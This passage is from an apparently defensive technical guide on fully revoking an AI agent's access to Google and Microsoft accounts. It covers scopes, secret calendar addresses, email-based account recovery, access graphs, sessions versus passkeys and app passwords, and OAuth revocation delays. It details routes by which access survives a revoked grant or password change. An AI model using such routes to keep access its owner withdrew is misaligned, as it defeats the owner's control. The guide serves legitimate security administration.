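| Shared calendar | `calendar` or `calendar.acls` | Standing access setting | No | Settings of that calendar: remove the person or group, or end public sharing |
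| Public calendar address | `calendar` or `calendar.acls`, to make the calendar public | Standing access setting | When public sharing ends | Settings of that calendar: end public sharing |
| Secret calendar address | Browser only | Credential in the form of a web address | No | Settings of that calendar, "Integrate calendar": choose "Reset" |
| File or folder shared with a person or group | `drive` or `drive.file` | Standing access setting | Only if it has an end date, at most a year ahead | "Share" window of the file or folder: remove the person or group |
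| Link open to anyone | `drive` or `drive.file` | Standing access setting; the link works like a credential | No | "Share" window: change general access to "Restricted" |
| Scheduled script | Authorization to manage scripts, after the owner turns on API access | Standing access, with its own authorization | No fixed date | Apps Script dashboard to find it; Google Account permissions page to remove its access |
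| Notifications from Outlook or OneDrive | Permission to read the data | Standing access setting | Yes: under 1, 7 or 30 days, but the app can renew | No entry in the mail or file settings: remove the app's grant to prevent renewal |
| Notifications from Google Drive | Access to the file or Drive | Standing access setting | Yes: at most 7 days for a whole Drive, but the app can replace them | No entry in Drive settings: remove the app's grant to prevent replacement |
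| App password | Browser only | Registered credential | No | App Passwords page of the Google Account: choose "Remove" |
| Passkey | Browser only | Registered credential | No | Security page: remove the passkey |
| Recovery phone or email | Browser only | Account setting that can help somebody reset the password | No | Security page: correct or remove it |
| Grant for another app | Browser only | Grant, with tokens for the other app | Depends on the provider's limits | List of linked apps: remove the app's access |

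Google's help pages contradict each other about app passwords. One says Google revokes them when the owner changes the account password, and another says a password change currently has no effect on them. Microsoft's app passwords remain valid after a password reset. With either provider, deleting each unwanted app password is safer than relying on a password change to revoke it.

### A secret calendar address

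A calendar's secret address, which the owner can find in the calendar's settings, works as a credential because anyone who has it can read the calendar without signing in. According to Google's *Sync your calendar with computer programs*, the address gives a read-only view of one calendar, so it doesn't let anyone edit events or open the mailbox. Some people with work or school accounts can't see the address because of their administrator's sharing settings.

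An app with an ordinary calendar grant doesn't appear to be able to get a calendar's secret address. Google lists 20 calendar scopes, and none mentions the address. The only scope for general calendar settings is read-only, and Google's sharing rules have no field for the address. But an agent in a signed-in browser can open the settings page and read it.

This difference disappears if the owner has also put the address somewhere else, such as in an email to a colleague. An agent with `gmail.readonly` and no calendar scope could come across that email, and the agent service might keep the address in a saved conversation. The service could then read the calendar even though the owner never approved calendar access.

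Removing the agent's grant or deleting the email doesn't change the address. The owner has to choose "Reset", which makes the old address invalid and creates a new one. Any calendar program the owner connected with the old address will then need the new one.

### A password in a stored file

Many people keep passwords in a document or spreadsheet. An agent with the `drive` scope can read such a file because the scope covers all the owner's files. If the file contains the password for the Google Account, the agent has found a registered credential without creating anything or opening the security page.

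The token's scope still prevents the agent from using it to change the recovery phone number or add a passkey. But anyone who has the password can try it on Google's normal sign-in page, where the token's limits don't apply. 2-Step Verification may stop that attempt, but it won't stop someone who has found an app password in the same file, because a program can use an app password without the second step.

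Scopes restrict the requests an agent can make, but not what somebody can do with the information it reads. The narrower `drive.file` scope helps because the agent can't read a password list that the owner has never used with the agent's app. Moving passwords from documents to a password manager before connecting an agent helps more, provided the agent can't also use the password manager.

If the agent may already have read the file, deleting it is not enough. The owner also has to change each password at the service that accepts it, which may be run by a different company from the one that stores the file. For an app password, the owner deletes the old one and creates a new one if a program still needs it. The owner should also search the mail and files the agent could access for recovery codes, API keys and secret calendar addresses, and replace any they find.

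## Accounts at other services that a mailbox can open or recover

An agent that reads mail may be able to access accounts whose passwords appear nowhere in the mailbox. Many services email a link or code when somebody creates an account, signs in or forgets a password, and then admit whoever uses it. *A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* (2019) says these services assume that only the account holder can open the mailbox. Once the owner connects an agent, the agent service can read the mail too.

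### When mail access is enough

An agent can use mail access to get into an account at another service only if three conditions hold, each of which fails for some accounts: the service accepts email as sufficient proof, the agent's scope lets it read the message, and no second factor blocks access.

#### Services that accept email alone

In *Email as a Master Key* (2018), Li, Wang and Sun manually examined the 500 websites with the most traffic. They could create accounts at 245 of them, and 239 of those offered account recovery. At 213 of those 239 (89.1%), access to the registered email address was enough to reset the password.

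Resetting a password doesn't always give access to an account, so Li and colleagues excluded two groups from their count of sites that a mailbox could open. Twelve sites also required a username that the mailbox wouldn't reveal. Others might block an unusual sign-in. To test for this, the researchers signed in from the same computer every day for a week and then, three weeks later, posed as a user in another country with a different browser and operating system. Only 14 of the 239 sites reacted to the change. That left 194 sites (81.1%) open to anyone with the mailbox. None of the six financial sites let users reset a password by email alone.

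Those figures predate passkeys, which replace a typed password with a cryptographic key kept on a device or in a password manager. In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter tested 50 major websites between August and October 2024, including shops, banks, airlines and email providers. One researcher went through sign-in and password reset at each site, and another repeated the steps. Of the 49 sites that let users sign in with a single factor, someone with access to only the user's email could sign in to 8 directly and 44 in total (89.8%) when password resets were included. The two studies used different samples and measured slightly different things, so they don't show a trend, but getting into accounts through email was still common in late 2024.

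Passkeys have so far done little to prevent access to other accounts through a mailbox. Wang and colleagues found 15 sites that accepted a passkey on its own and none that relied on passkeys exclusively. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) scanned the 100,000 most popular websites and found passkey support at 11.3% of those it could check, often only through an outside sign-in such as Google's. The large providers mostly offered passkeys alongside passwords. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind the standard, reports that 75% of 11,000 consumers surveyed in ten countries had enabled at least one passkey. But adding a passkey to a shop account does little to protect it from someone who can read the owner's mailbox if the shop still resets the password by email.

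#### Messages the agent can read

A scope such as `gmail.readonly` or Microsoft's `Mail.Read` lets an agent read the full text of messages, including links and codes. Most of these expire quickly, so old ones are usually harmless, but an assistant that watches for new mail will see them while they still work. *A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* describes sites that instead email the original password, or a new one that the user never has to change. That password could still work years later, and the agent can read the message even if it arrived long before the owner connected the agent.

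Someone also has to use the link or code. An assistant that can only read and draft mail can't open a reset page, but the agent service's staff, or a thief with a copy of the token, could open the link in any browser. The percentages above therefore describe what a reader of the mailbox could do. None of these studies measured how often agents or agent services do it.

#### Second factors

Whether a second factor helps depends on what it is. Wang and colleagues write the rules of each site as logical expressions, with X for access to the account, P for the password, E for email and A for an authenticator app. The arrow means "is enough for" and ∧ means "and". Suppose a travel site asks for the password and a code sent by email, and also resets forgotten passwords by email:

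- X ⇐ P ∧ E
- P ⇐ E

Since E provides P, the two rules reduce to X ⇐ E. The site requires two factors, but the mailbox supplies both. If the second factor is instead a code from an authenticator app (A), the first rule becomes X ⇐ P ∧ A, which reduces to X ⇐ E ∧ A, so the mailbox alone is no longer enough.

Of the 50 sites, 33 offered two-factor sign-in. With it switched on, 18 of them still reset the password by email alone, but email alone opened only 6 accounts because the others required a factor from outside the mailbox. Without two-factor sign-in, email alone opened 44 out of 49. However, only one site required a second factor from the start, and 17 didn't offer one. These figures imply that an owner who switched on two-factor sign-in wherever possible would still have between 18 and 23 accounts out of 50 that email alone could open.

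An agent that has also read the owner's passwords can open some accounts without a reset, because the password and email together were enough at 12 of the 33 sites.

An agent in a browser signed in to the owner's Google account may be able to enter other services where the owner uses "Sign in with Google", without reading any mail. Li and colleagues found such sign-in options, from Google, Facebook and others, at 136 of the 239 sites they studied. After a browser agent has used the account, the owner can start by checking the "Sign in with Google" entries on the linked apps page.

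### Drawing the connections

*User Account Access Graphs* (Hammann et al., 2019) introduced a way to map these dependencies. Each point in the graph is an account, device or credential, and an arrow from one to another means the first helps to open the second. Arrows of the same colour into an account are all needed together, while different colours are alternative ways in. The paper used these graphs to search one user's setup automatically for weaknesses and for the risk of being locked out.

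*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) adds scores to such graphs. The strongest factor sets the score when a service requires several, and the weakest sets it when the service offers alternatives. A long password therefore doesn't raise the score of an account that anyone with access to the mailbox can reset.

Real account graphs are larger than most people expect. For *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people and drew a graph of 30 to 59 vertices for each, without trying to include every account. The participants were young and some were recruited at universities, so the numbers may not hold for other groups. Seven of the graphs contained loops, three of them because two email accounts were each other's recovery address. If an owner with this arrangement lets an agent read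 one mailbox, the agent may be able to get into the other as well.

Here is a small graph for the assistant from the earlier example. It shows only the routes that go through the mailbox and leaves out the owner's own passwords.

```
Assistant's grant --> Main mailbox

Main mailbox --> News site      (sign-in link)
Main mailbox --> Shop           (password reset)
Main mailbox --> Travel site    (password reset and emailed code)
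Main mailbox --> Old mailbox    (password reset)
Old mailbox  --> Photo storage  (password reset)

Main mailbox + authenticator app --> Project tool
Main mailbox + phone             --> Bank
```

The agent service could reach five of the seven accounts while the grant is in force. One of the five is the photo storage account, although its messages never arrive in the main mailbox.

Suppose the assistant can also use a browser on the company's server, and the owner gave it three errands in the spring. It signed in to the travel site to book a hotel, and that session is still open. The owner had forgotten the password for the shop, so the assistant set a new one and stored it in order to return a purchase. It also set and stored a new password for the old mailbox, where it needed to find a contract. In June the owner removes the assistant's grant.

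| Account | Reachable before removal? | Reachable after removal? |
|---|---|---|
| News site | Yes | No |
| Shop | Yes | Yes, with the stored password |
| Travel site | Yes | Yes, until the session ends |
| Old mailbox | Yes | Yes, with the stored password |
| Photo storage | Yes | Yes, through the old mailbox |
| Project tool | No | No |
| Bank | No | No |

The assistant can still reach four accounts, and removing the grant has cut off only the news site. The assistant did nothing wrong. It needed the main mailbox to set up its access to the shop and the old mailbox, but it can keep using both without the main mailbox. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends the graphs to cover credentials being added and removed over time. A graph drawn in June from the owner's current settings could easily omit a session that began in April.

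The old mailbox is the most urgent of the four because it gives access to another account. If the owner secures the photo storage first, the agent service could still use the old mailbox to reset the storage password. The travel site may be less serious because an open session there may not give full access. Hammann and colleagues represent the two separately, since a service may ask for the password again before allowing changes to security settings.

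### Keeping sign-in messages away from the agent

The simplest protection is a narrower scope. An assistant that only sends messages doesn't need to read mail and can use Google's `gmail.send`. For agents that sort mail, Google's `gmail.metadata` shows headers and labels but not the message text, and Microsoft's `Mail.ReadBasic` leaves out the body, preview and attachments. These scopes hide reset links, which are in the body, but still show the subject line, where some services put the sign-in code. The assistant in the example needs a broader scope because it has to read messages to draft replies.

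A separate mailbox works better for an agent like that. The owner gives the agent its own address, sends it the correspondence it should handle, and keeps the accounts at other services registered to a mailbox the agent can't read. But a rule that forwards everything also forwards reset messages, and *Web password recovery* (2018) lists forwarding, deliberate or accidental, among the ways email recovery fails. Forwarding only mail from named clients or colleagues avoids most of this risk.

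If separating the mail is too much work, the owner can register the most important accounts to a different address and protect them with an authenticator app or another factor that doesn't arrive by email.

When an agent with a separate mailbox retires, the owner should move any accounts the agent opened with that address to another address, or close them, before giving the mailbox up. *Web password recovery* points out that email addresses aren't permanent, and a later holder of the same address could receive the reset messages.

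Mail providers could also protect recovery messages. Li and colleagues built a prototype in which the website marks a recovery message with a special header. The mail provider then withholds the text and delivers only a link, and the recipient has to pass a second check to read the original. An agent with full mail access would fetch the link but not the original message. Li and colleagues estimated that recovery messages make up about 0.4% of mail, so users would rarely face the extra check. The scheme works only if both the website and the mail provider support it.

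### Searching the mailbox afterwards

After removing an agent's grant, the owner can search the mailbox for signs of access at other services. The search should run from the day the owner approved the agent to the day its access actually ended, and it should include the archive, spam and deleted messages. Useful finds include:

- welcome messages and requests to confirm an address, which may point to new accounts
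- sign-in links, codes and notices about a new device, which may point to open sessions
- notices that somebody reset a password, added a passkey or changed the registered address.

Searching a mailbox for obvious words won't find everything. *Maybe there's only one passkey?* (Daffalla, Myers and colleagues, 2026) notes that LinkedIn emails a six-digit code before it lets a user add a passkey, but the message doesn't mention passkeys. LinkedIn also sent no notice about sign-ins from a new device. Searching by the names of the services the owner uses, as well as by subject, is safer.

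Emailed passwords, recovery codes and API keys may be older than the agent's access, so the search for them has to cover the whole mailbox.

*Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, proposes building the graph automatically from the owner's email archive and the data exports that privacy laws require companies to provide. This could help an owner who has forgotten many of their accounts, but the archive may be missing deleted messages. Wang and colleagues warn that an intruder who controls a mailbox can delete the notices that would reveal the intrusion. An agent with permission to delete mail could also remove them, perhaps while tidying up. Finding no such notices is therefore weak evidence that there was no intrusion. For accounts that hold money or can recover other accounts, the owner should also check the list of devices and recent sign-ins at the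 service itself.

When the search turns up an account the agent may have used, the owner has to secure it at that service. Changing the password may leave a passkey or an open session in place. Daffalla and colleagues asked 31 people to clean up test accounts at Google, PayPal and LinkedIn after a simulated intrusion. The participants had to remove an unfamiliar passkey, change the password and make sure the intruder's sessions had ended. None of them did all of this without help, although 14 had technical degrees.

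## Ending a session and removing a registered credential

In the clean-up test by Daffalla and colleagues, participants had to end the intruder's sessions and delete an unfamiliar passkey in separate steps. An owner who retires an agent may have to do the same. Signing out everywhere ends current sessions, but the holder of a registered credential, such as a passkey, can start a new one. An owner could easily assume that signing out also removes the credential.

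### What each act changes at the provider

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) defines both ending a session and removing a registered credential. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the guidelines for federal agencies. Google and Microsoft don't have to apply them to ordinary accounts, but the definitions fit those accounts well.

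*Session Management*, part of NIST's guidelines, describes a session as a connection between a piece of software, such as a browser, and a service. The session starts when somebody signs in and the service issues a secret, usually a cookie. The software can continue the session for as long as the service accepts that secret. The session ends when the user logs out, is inactive for too long, or reaches an overall time limit.

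NIST requires the software to erase or invalidate the secret at logout. If a browser only erases its own copy, a copy elsewhere might still work, such as cookies that an agent service may have saved from the browser on its own server.

NIST calls the things people sign in with, such as passwords and passkeys but not cookies, authenticators. It defines invalidating an authenticator as removing its binding to the account. An invalidated passkey may still be on somebody's phone, but the provider no longer accepts it for that account. API keys and client secrets identify a program instead of a person, so NIST's term doesn't really cover them, but when one is revoked, the provider likewise stops accepting it for new access.

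If an agent in the owner's browser has added a passkey, the owner has to both sign out everywhere and delete the passkey to end the access. Signing out everywhere stops the agent's cookie from working, but whoever holds the passkey can sign in again. Deleting only the passkey prevents new sign-ins with it, but a session that somebody already opened with it may continue, because that session now depends on its cookie.

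NIST also requires services to record every authenticator on an account and the date it was added, and to notify the user of each addition. Google gives administrators a similar record. According to *Manage a user's security settings*, the "Passkeys & security keys" table lists when and where each key was added and last used. Any key added while an agent was working in a signed-in browser is worth checking, and if nobody can explain it, deleting it is safer. NIST notes that leaving a compromised authenticator in place usually does more harm than invalidating a sound one by mistake.

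### How Microsoft's sign-out command works

Microsoft's command for signing a user out everywhere, `revokeSignInSessions`, sets the user's `signInSessionsValidFromDateTime` to the current time. Refresh tokens and browser cookies issued before that time become invalid. The administrator doesn't need to know which apps hold tokens or where they store them.

Suppose an employee connected an assistant to a work account in March, and an administrator runs the command at 10:00 on 12 June. The command may take a few minutes to take effect, and an access token the assistant already holds may work a little longer. When the assistant next tries to use its refresh token, Microsoft returns an error. To get a new refresh token, the assistant has to send the employee to Microsoft's sign-in page. If the employee signs in at 11:00, Microsoft issues a token that is newer than the stored date, and the assistant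 has access again.

The command leaves the employee's consent in place. Microsoft says it makes users sign in again to apps they previously consented to, so the employee would probably see no new consent screen at 11:00. An administrator who wants to keep the assistant out also has to remove its permissions.

Users can run the command for themselves, and administrators can run it for others. It doesn't support personal Microsoft accounts. Two of the permissions that let an app run it are for agents' user accounts (the optional second accounts in Entra Agent ID), so administrators can apparently use it to sign those accounts out too.

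The "Revoke sessions" button on a user's Overview page in the Entra admin center does the same as the command, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Rationalizes Session Revocation for User Accounts*. For years there was also a "Revoke multifactor authentication sessions" button, which applied only to an older way of requiring a second sign-in step. Microsoft announced that it would start replacing this button in February 2026, but administrators who follow older instructions may still look for it.

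For emergencies, Microsoft combines the "Revoke sessions" button with a block on new sign-ins. Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's instructions, says the administrator selects the user, chooses "Edit" under "Account status", clears "Account enabled", saves the change and then presses "Revoke sessions". This suits a departed employee or a compromised account. It is a poor way to retire an agent whose owner still needs the account, because it locks the owner out too.

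### Why an agent can survive a sign-out everywhere

An owner who relies on signing out everywhere is making an argument like this:

1. Signing out everywhere ends every session.
2. The agent acts only through sessions.
3. So the agent no longer has access.

Even if both premises are true, they show only that the agent has no access at that moment. It could regain access if it held anything that can start a new session, so the argument must also assume that it doesn't.

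The argument holds in the common case where an agent reaches a Microsoft work account only through OAuth, on the user's behalf, and has no other credentials there. Calling `revokeSignInSessions` stops the agent's refresh token from working. Once any remaining access token expires, the agent has no access until the user signs in through it again. In other arrangements, either premise of the argument can be false.

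#### Sessions that continue

When a user opens another company's app with a Microsoft work account, the browser receives two session tokens, one from Microsoft and one from the app. Microsoft can't directly revoke the app's token. The app may occasionally send the user back to Microsoft for a new check, but it might never do so while its own session is valid. An agent that signed in to an expenses tool with the user's Microsoft account in April could therefore still be using the tool in June, after an administrator has revoked the user's sessions. NIST describes the same separation for this kind of sign-in generally, with the provider and each app managing their own sessions.

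Some apps end their sessions when they learn of a change at the provider. Google's Cross-Account Protection service notifies only participating apps of events such as someone signing the account out of its devices or browsers. According to Notebookcheck, it does not notify them when the owner changes the account password.

A session at another service can also restore access to an account. Some companies have their employees sign in to Google through a separate identity provider, a service that verifies users' identities for other services. If an administrator resets only the Google cookies, the employee's session at the identity provider may still give access to the Google Account. Google tells administrators to end the identity provider's session first.

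Microsoft's `revokeSignInSessions` command doesn't sign out external users. A consultant who works as a guest in a client's Microsoft directory signs in through their own employer's directory. If the client's administrator runs the command for the consultant, the consultant's sessions continue, and so does any agent's access through them. The employer's administrator has to revoke the sessions.

Google's sign-out controls generally cover less than Microsoft's. To sign a user out, an administrator opens the user's page in the Google Admin console, selects "Security" and "Sign-in cookies", and chooses "Reset". Google says in one place that the reset doesn't sign the user out of apps such as Gmail and Drive for desktop, but elsewhere says it covers all Workspace applications. Either way, Google lists revoking outside apps' access as an additional step. Signing a user out would therefore stop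 an assistant's refresh token from working at Microsoft but apparently not at Google.

Changing the password of a personal Google Account signs the owner out everywhere except on devices the owner uses to confirm a sign-in, some devices with third-party apps that the owner has given account access, and connected home devices. A desktop agent on the owner's laptop might fall under the third-party app exception.

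#### Credentials that can start new access

An agent with an app password doesn't need the owner's session, so it can sign in again after the owner has signed out everywhere. An agent with a passkey can do the same, but the passkey opens a normal browser session and may give wider access.

API keys often keep working after a user logs out, too. For example, *Sign Out of All Sessions (Global Logout)*, a page from the business software company SKU.io, describes a command that signs a user out of every browser and device by adding 1 to a version number stored for the user and deleting the user's session tokens. Personal access tokens, long-lived keys for programs, continue to work until the user revokes them individually in the settings. Tokens that connect the account to warehouses and sales channels also continue to work.

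Client secrets and private keys belong to applications, so signing out a person doesn't affect them. A company could sign out every employee, and an agent that uses a Google service account would keep running.

Microsoft lets agent identities in Entra request tokens either for themselves or on behalf of a signed-in user. Revoking the user's sessions should end only the agent's access on that user's behalf. To end the agent's other access, an administrator has to disable the agent or its blueprint.

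Microsoft and Google give administrators separate controls for ending sessions and removing credentials. Microsoft lists resetting a password, revoking sessions and deleting app passwords as separate actions. The user's security page in Google's Admin console has individual controls for cookies, passkeys, app passwords and connected apps.

### What a password change ends at Microsoft

When an owner changes a password, the old one stops working for new sign-ins. At Microsoft, whether existing cookies and tokens also stop working depends on who changes the password, where they change it and how the user originally signed in.

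The table below follows Microsoft's list for work and school accounts. "Password" refers to cookies and tokens from a sign-in with a password, and "other" refers to those from a sign-in without one, such as a passkey sign-in. The last column covers confidential clients, such as an assistant that runs on a company's server. The other token columns cover public clients.

| Event | Cookie (password) | Token (password) | Cookie (other) | Token (other) | Confidential client's token |
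|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password expires | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| User changes the password | Ends | Ends | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| User resets a forgotten password | Ends | Ends | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Administrator resets it in the Azure portal | Ends | Ends | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | Ends | Ends | Continues | Ends | Ends |
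| Administrator resets it in the Microsoft 365 admin center | Ends | Ends | Continues | Ends | Ends |
| User revokes their own refresh tokens | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Single sign-out | Ends | Continues | Ends | Continues | Continues |

The most important entry for agents is the confidential client's token, which stays valid when users change their own passwords. If an employee becomes suspicious of an assistant and immediately changes their password, they will have to sign in again in the browser, but the assistant's server will keep reading their mail with the refresh token it received months ago.

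Whether an administrator's password reset ends the assistant's token depends on which Microsoft website the administrator uses. A reset in the Entra admin center or the Microsoft 365 admin center ends the token, but a reset in the Azure portal doesn't. An instruction to "reset the password" is therefore incomplete unless it names the website.

No password change or reset in the table ends a browser session that the user opened without a password. If an employee signs in with a passkey and then lets an agent work in that browser, the agent's session survives even a reset in the Entra admin center. As more people use passkeys, resetting a password will probably end fewer sessions.

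Revoking the refresh tokens ends everything in the table, including the cookies. If an administrator also presses "Revoke sessions" after resetting a password, it doesn't matter which portal they used. The exception for guests still applies.

### What a password change ends at Google

When the owner of a Google account changes its password, Google revokes tokens whose scopes include Gmail. Tokens for only the calendar, contacts, photos or Drive remain valid.

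The rule for company accounts dates from October 2016. Winser and Chun (2016) explain in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* that Google had planned to include more scopes but limited the change to mail to reduce confusion for administrators and disruption for users. Notebookcheck found the same limit in Google's developer documentation in September 2026.

One mail scope is enough for Google to revoke a token that covers several services. An app that uses one token for mail, calendar and files loses access to all three. Google revokes the access token as well as the refresh token, so the app shouldn't be able to keep using the access token until its normal expiry.

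The rule has several exceptions, some of them easy to overlook:

- Scripts built with Google Apps Script are exempt, as noted earlier.
- When the rule took effect, Google also exempted apps installed from its marketplace for company customers. Google's current help page doesn't mention this exemption, so an administrator shouldn't assume that a marketplace app has lost access.
- If the owner changes the password on an Android device, that device keeps the token it uses to synchronise the account.
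- A mail program connected through IMAP, an older protocol for reading mail, can continue its current session until the access token expires, usually within an hour.
- An administrator's script may set the same password again through Google's programming interface. If it encodes the password in the same way, Google doesn't count this as a change and shouldn't revoke any tokens.

After a password change, the owner may soon receive a request to reconnect the agent. Winser and Chun tell developers to detect revoked tokens, notify the user and ask for authorization again. This is convenient for someone who still uses the app, but an owner who approves the request out of habit restores the access that the password change ended. Anyone who wants the agent gone should ignore the request and check the list of linked apps for a remaining entry.

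### App passwords after a password change

Microsoft's app passwords survive a password reset, so Microsoft advises users who suspect that somebody has broken into their account to delete the old app passwords and create new ones. A user can have up to 40 and may have forgotten some of them. According to Microsoft's *Manage app passwords for a work or school account*, the user can delete each one on the "Security info" page of their account. A deleted app password can appear to work for up to a day because a program may still have a token that it obtained earlier.

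Administrators can also stop users from creating app passwords. Existing app passwords keep working after the administrator turns the feature off, but users can no longer manage or delete them, so it is better to delete unwanted ones first. Microsoft also recommends a Conditional Access rule that blocks older sign-in methods, which prevents any remaining app passwords from working.

The conflict between Google's help pages mentioned earlier can be largely resolved. Google's *Reset a user's password*, written for administrators, agrees with its account help that Google revokes all app passwords after a reset and users have to create new ones.

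Google probably now revokes app passwords both when owners change their own password, which the account help covers, and when somebody else resets it, which the administrators' page covers. Another official page still contradicts this, but the answer there is in a list of questions about a different rule. Google adds in that list that it will announce any changes, so the answer is probably out of date. In case it is still accurate, the owner should check the App Passwords page after a password change or reset to make sure the old entries are gone.

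### The assistant and the file tool after a new password

Suppose the owner in the earlier example stops using both the assistant and the same company's file tool, and changes the Google password, expecting this to end the company's access.

Google revokes the assistant's tokens because they include a mail scope. The company can no longer use them to read the mailbox, move appointments or open files. The file tool's refresh token has no mail scope, so it still works, and the company can keep reading the owner's documents. The owner might not suspect this, especially if the assistant promptly reports that it has lost its connection.

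The outcome depends on how the company divided the permissions. If it had asked the owner to approve the same access through two connections, one for mail and one for calendar and files, the new password would have ended only the mail connection.

The table compares this with other steps, and with the same two products connected to a Microsoft work account. Both products are assumed to run on the company's servers. The table also includes an app password and a passkey added to the account while the agent was in use.

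| Step | Assistant | File tool | App password | Passkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google Account** | | | | |
| Owner changes the password | Loses access | Keeps access | Stops working | Still works |
| Administrator resets only the sign-in cookies | Keeps access | Keeps access | Still works | Still works |
| Owner removes both products from the linked apps | Loses access | Loses access | Still works | Still works |
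| **Microsoft work account** | | | | |
| Owner changes the password | Keeps access | Keeps access | Still works | Still works |
| Administrator resets the password in the Entra admin center | Loses access until the next sign-in | Loses access until the next sign-in | Still works | Still works |
| Administrator presses "Revoke sessions" | Loses access until the next sign-in | Loses access until the next sign-in | Still works | Still works |

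No single step stops all four. For the Google Account, the owner could remove both products from the linked apps, delete the passkey and change the password. Changing the password should also revoke the app password.

### Hard cases

#### Refresh tokens

A refresh token is hard to classify. Like a cookie, it comes from an earlier sign-in and can't be typed into the provider's sign-in page. But an agent can use it to obtain new access tokens after the sign-in session has ended.

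The control that ends an agent's access depends on the provider. At Microsoft, revoking the user's sessions ends it. At Google, removing the app's grant is the reliable way, because a password change works only if the token has a mail scope.

Some systems also let an administrator revoke one refresh token and leave the grant in place. Auth0 offers a choice about whether revoking a token also deletes the grant. Deleting the grant ends every token issued under it. If the grant remains, other tokens may still work, for example when the owner has connected the same agent more than once. Deleting the grant is better when the owner no longer wants the agent.

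#### Registered devices

Google's list of devices is partly a list of sessions. According to *See devices with account access*, one device can have several sessions, and granting an app access to account data can create another. Several entries with the same name may therefore come from one device or several. Google advises owners who aren't sure to sign out of all those sessions. Automatic synchronisation can also produce the times in the list, so a recent time doesn't prove that a person or an agent was active.

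An Android phone can hold both a session and a registered credential, because Google automatically creates a passkey on the phone when a user signs in. If a company let an agent operate an Android phone under an employee's account and now wants to retire the phone, the administrator removes this passkey through the phone's entry under "Connected applications". The passkey table has no control for removing it.

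Even then, if the administrator resets the cookies but leaves the password unchanged, anyone who knows the password can sign in on the phone again, and Google creates another passkey. To prevent this, Google tells administrators to reset the password before the cookies.

Microsoft keeps a separate record of the devices a user has registered. In its emergency instructions, Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user and revoke the refresh tokens, then disable those devices. Disabling devices requires a different administrative role, so the person who signs the user out may have to ask a colleague to do it.

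#### One connection or the whole client

Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes how an administrator can remove an agent's access to Agent Builder, either for one user or for everyone. Agent Builder lets external AI programs use its tools through MCP. Revoking a connection ends one user's access but leaves the client registered, so that user can reconnect by authorizing it again.

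Revoking the client ends all its connections. Users can't reconnect through it, although they can use another active client if the organisation has one. Before confirming, the administrator sees how many active connections the change will affect. Elastic allows a client or connection to be deleted only after it has been revoked. A revoked connection that isn't deleted stays visible for 90 days, which could help an administrator check later what the agent had access to.

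A Google administrator can remove a connected app from one employee's account, but this is similar to revoking a connection, because the employee can restore the app's access by signing in to it again. To prevent this, the administrator has to block the scopes the app needs or allow only approved apps.

Neither option is automatic when an employee leaves. In Elastic's product, removing someone from the company's identity provider doesn't revoke the connections that person made, so an administrator has to revoke them by hand.

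## The delay between revocation and loss of access

The agent may keep its access for a while even after the owner or administrator has used the right control to revoke it. OAuth separates the issuer, which hands out tokens and records revocations, from the services that hold the mail, calendar and files. Revoking access changes the issuer's records, but the agent loses access only when the service holding the data refuses a request. The length of the delay depends largely on how that service checks tokens.

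### Tokens a service checks by itself and tokens it looks up

A self-contained access token includes its expiry time and permissions and is signed by the issuer. The service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and reads the rest from the token. It doesn't contact the issuer, so it can't detect that the agent's access has been revoked. Microsoft Entra issues tokens of this kind. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an administrator who disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens may have to wait up to 90 minutes for the last access token to stop working.

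A reference token is a string that the service cannot interpret on its own. The service has to query the issuer to find out what the token allows and whether it is still valid. Revocation can therefore take effect at the agent's next request, but every request may require an extra message to the issuer.

### Who notifies whom

#### Token revocation: the client notifies the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, defines a web address to which a client can send a token it no longer needs. An agent service might use it when the owner presses "disconnect". The issuer checks the client's identity, confirms that the token belongs to that client, and invalidates the token. Issuers that follow the standard must accept refresh tokens for revocation and should accept access tokens.

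The service that holds the mail is not involved in this exchange. If it checks tokens without contacting the issuer, it can continue to accept an access token after the issuer has revoked it. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest either short-lived access tokens or a separate connection between the issuer and the service, which no standard covered at the time.

A success code from the issuer does not prove that it revoked a working token. The issuer sends the same code when it receives an invalid token, so an agent service that submits the wrong string still sees a success. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the agent service must assume that the token still exists, and it can try again later only if it has kept its own copy.

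Only the client can use the token revocation address, so the owner depends on the agent service to revoke the token there. Google offers such an address, but Insinuator found that Microsoft's Entra doesn't. The owner of a Microsoft account therefore can't expect "disconnect" to revoke the token this way.

#### Token introspection: the service asks the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) standardises the look-up. The service sends the token to the issuer, which replies that it is active or inactive. If the token is active, the issuer can add details such as its scopes, client and expiry time. The issuer shouldn't say why a token is inactive, so the service can't tell from the reply whether it was revoked or expired.

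To save time, a service may store the reply and reuse it. Suppose it stores replies for five minutes and last checked the assistant's token at 9:59. If the owner revokes the token at 10:00, the service may still accept it until 10:04. Richer forbids services from keeping a reply beyond the token's expiry time and notes that highly sensitive systems can turn off this storage.

Introspection doesn't help with services that never check tokens with the issuer. Entra has no introspection endpoint, and according to Insinuator, Microsoft's reason is that checking every request with the issuer would take too many resources and wouldn't scale. Another proposal would have let services download a list of revoked tokens, but it expired without becoming a standard.

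#### Continuous access evaluation: the issuer notifies the service

In Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE), Entra notifies services when something important changes, and a service can reject a token that hasn't expired. The app then has to request a new one from Entra. A service can also report to Entra that a user has moved to a different network.

Microsoft lists five events that trigger a notification:

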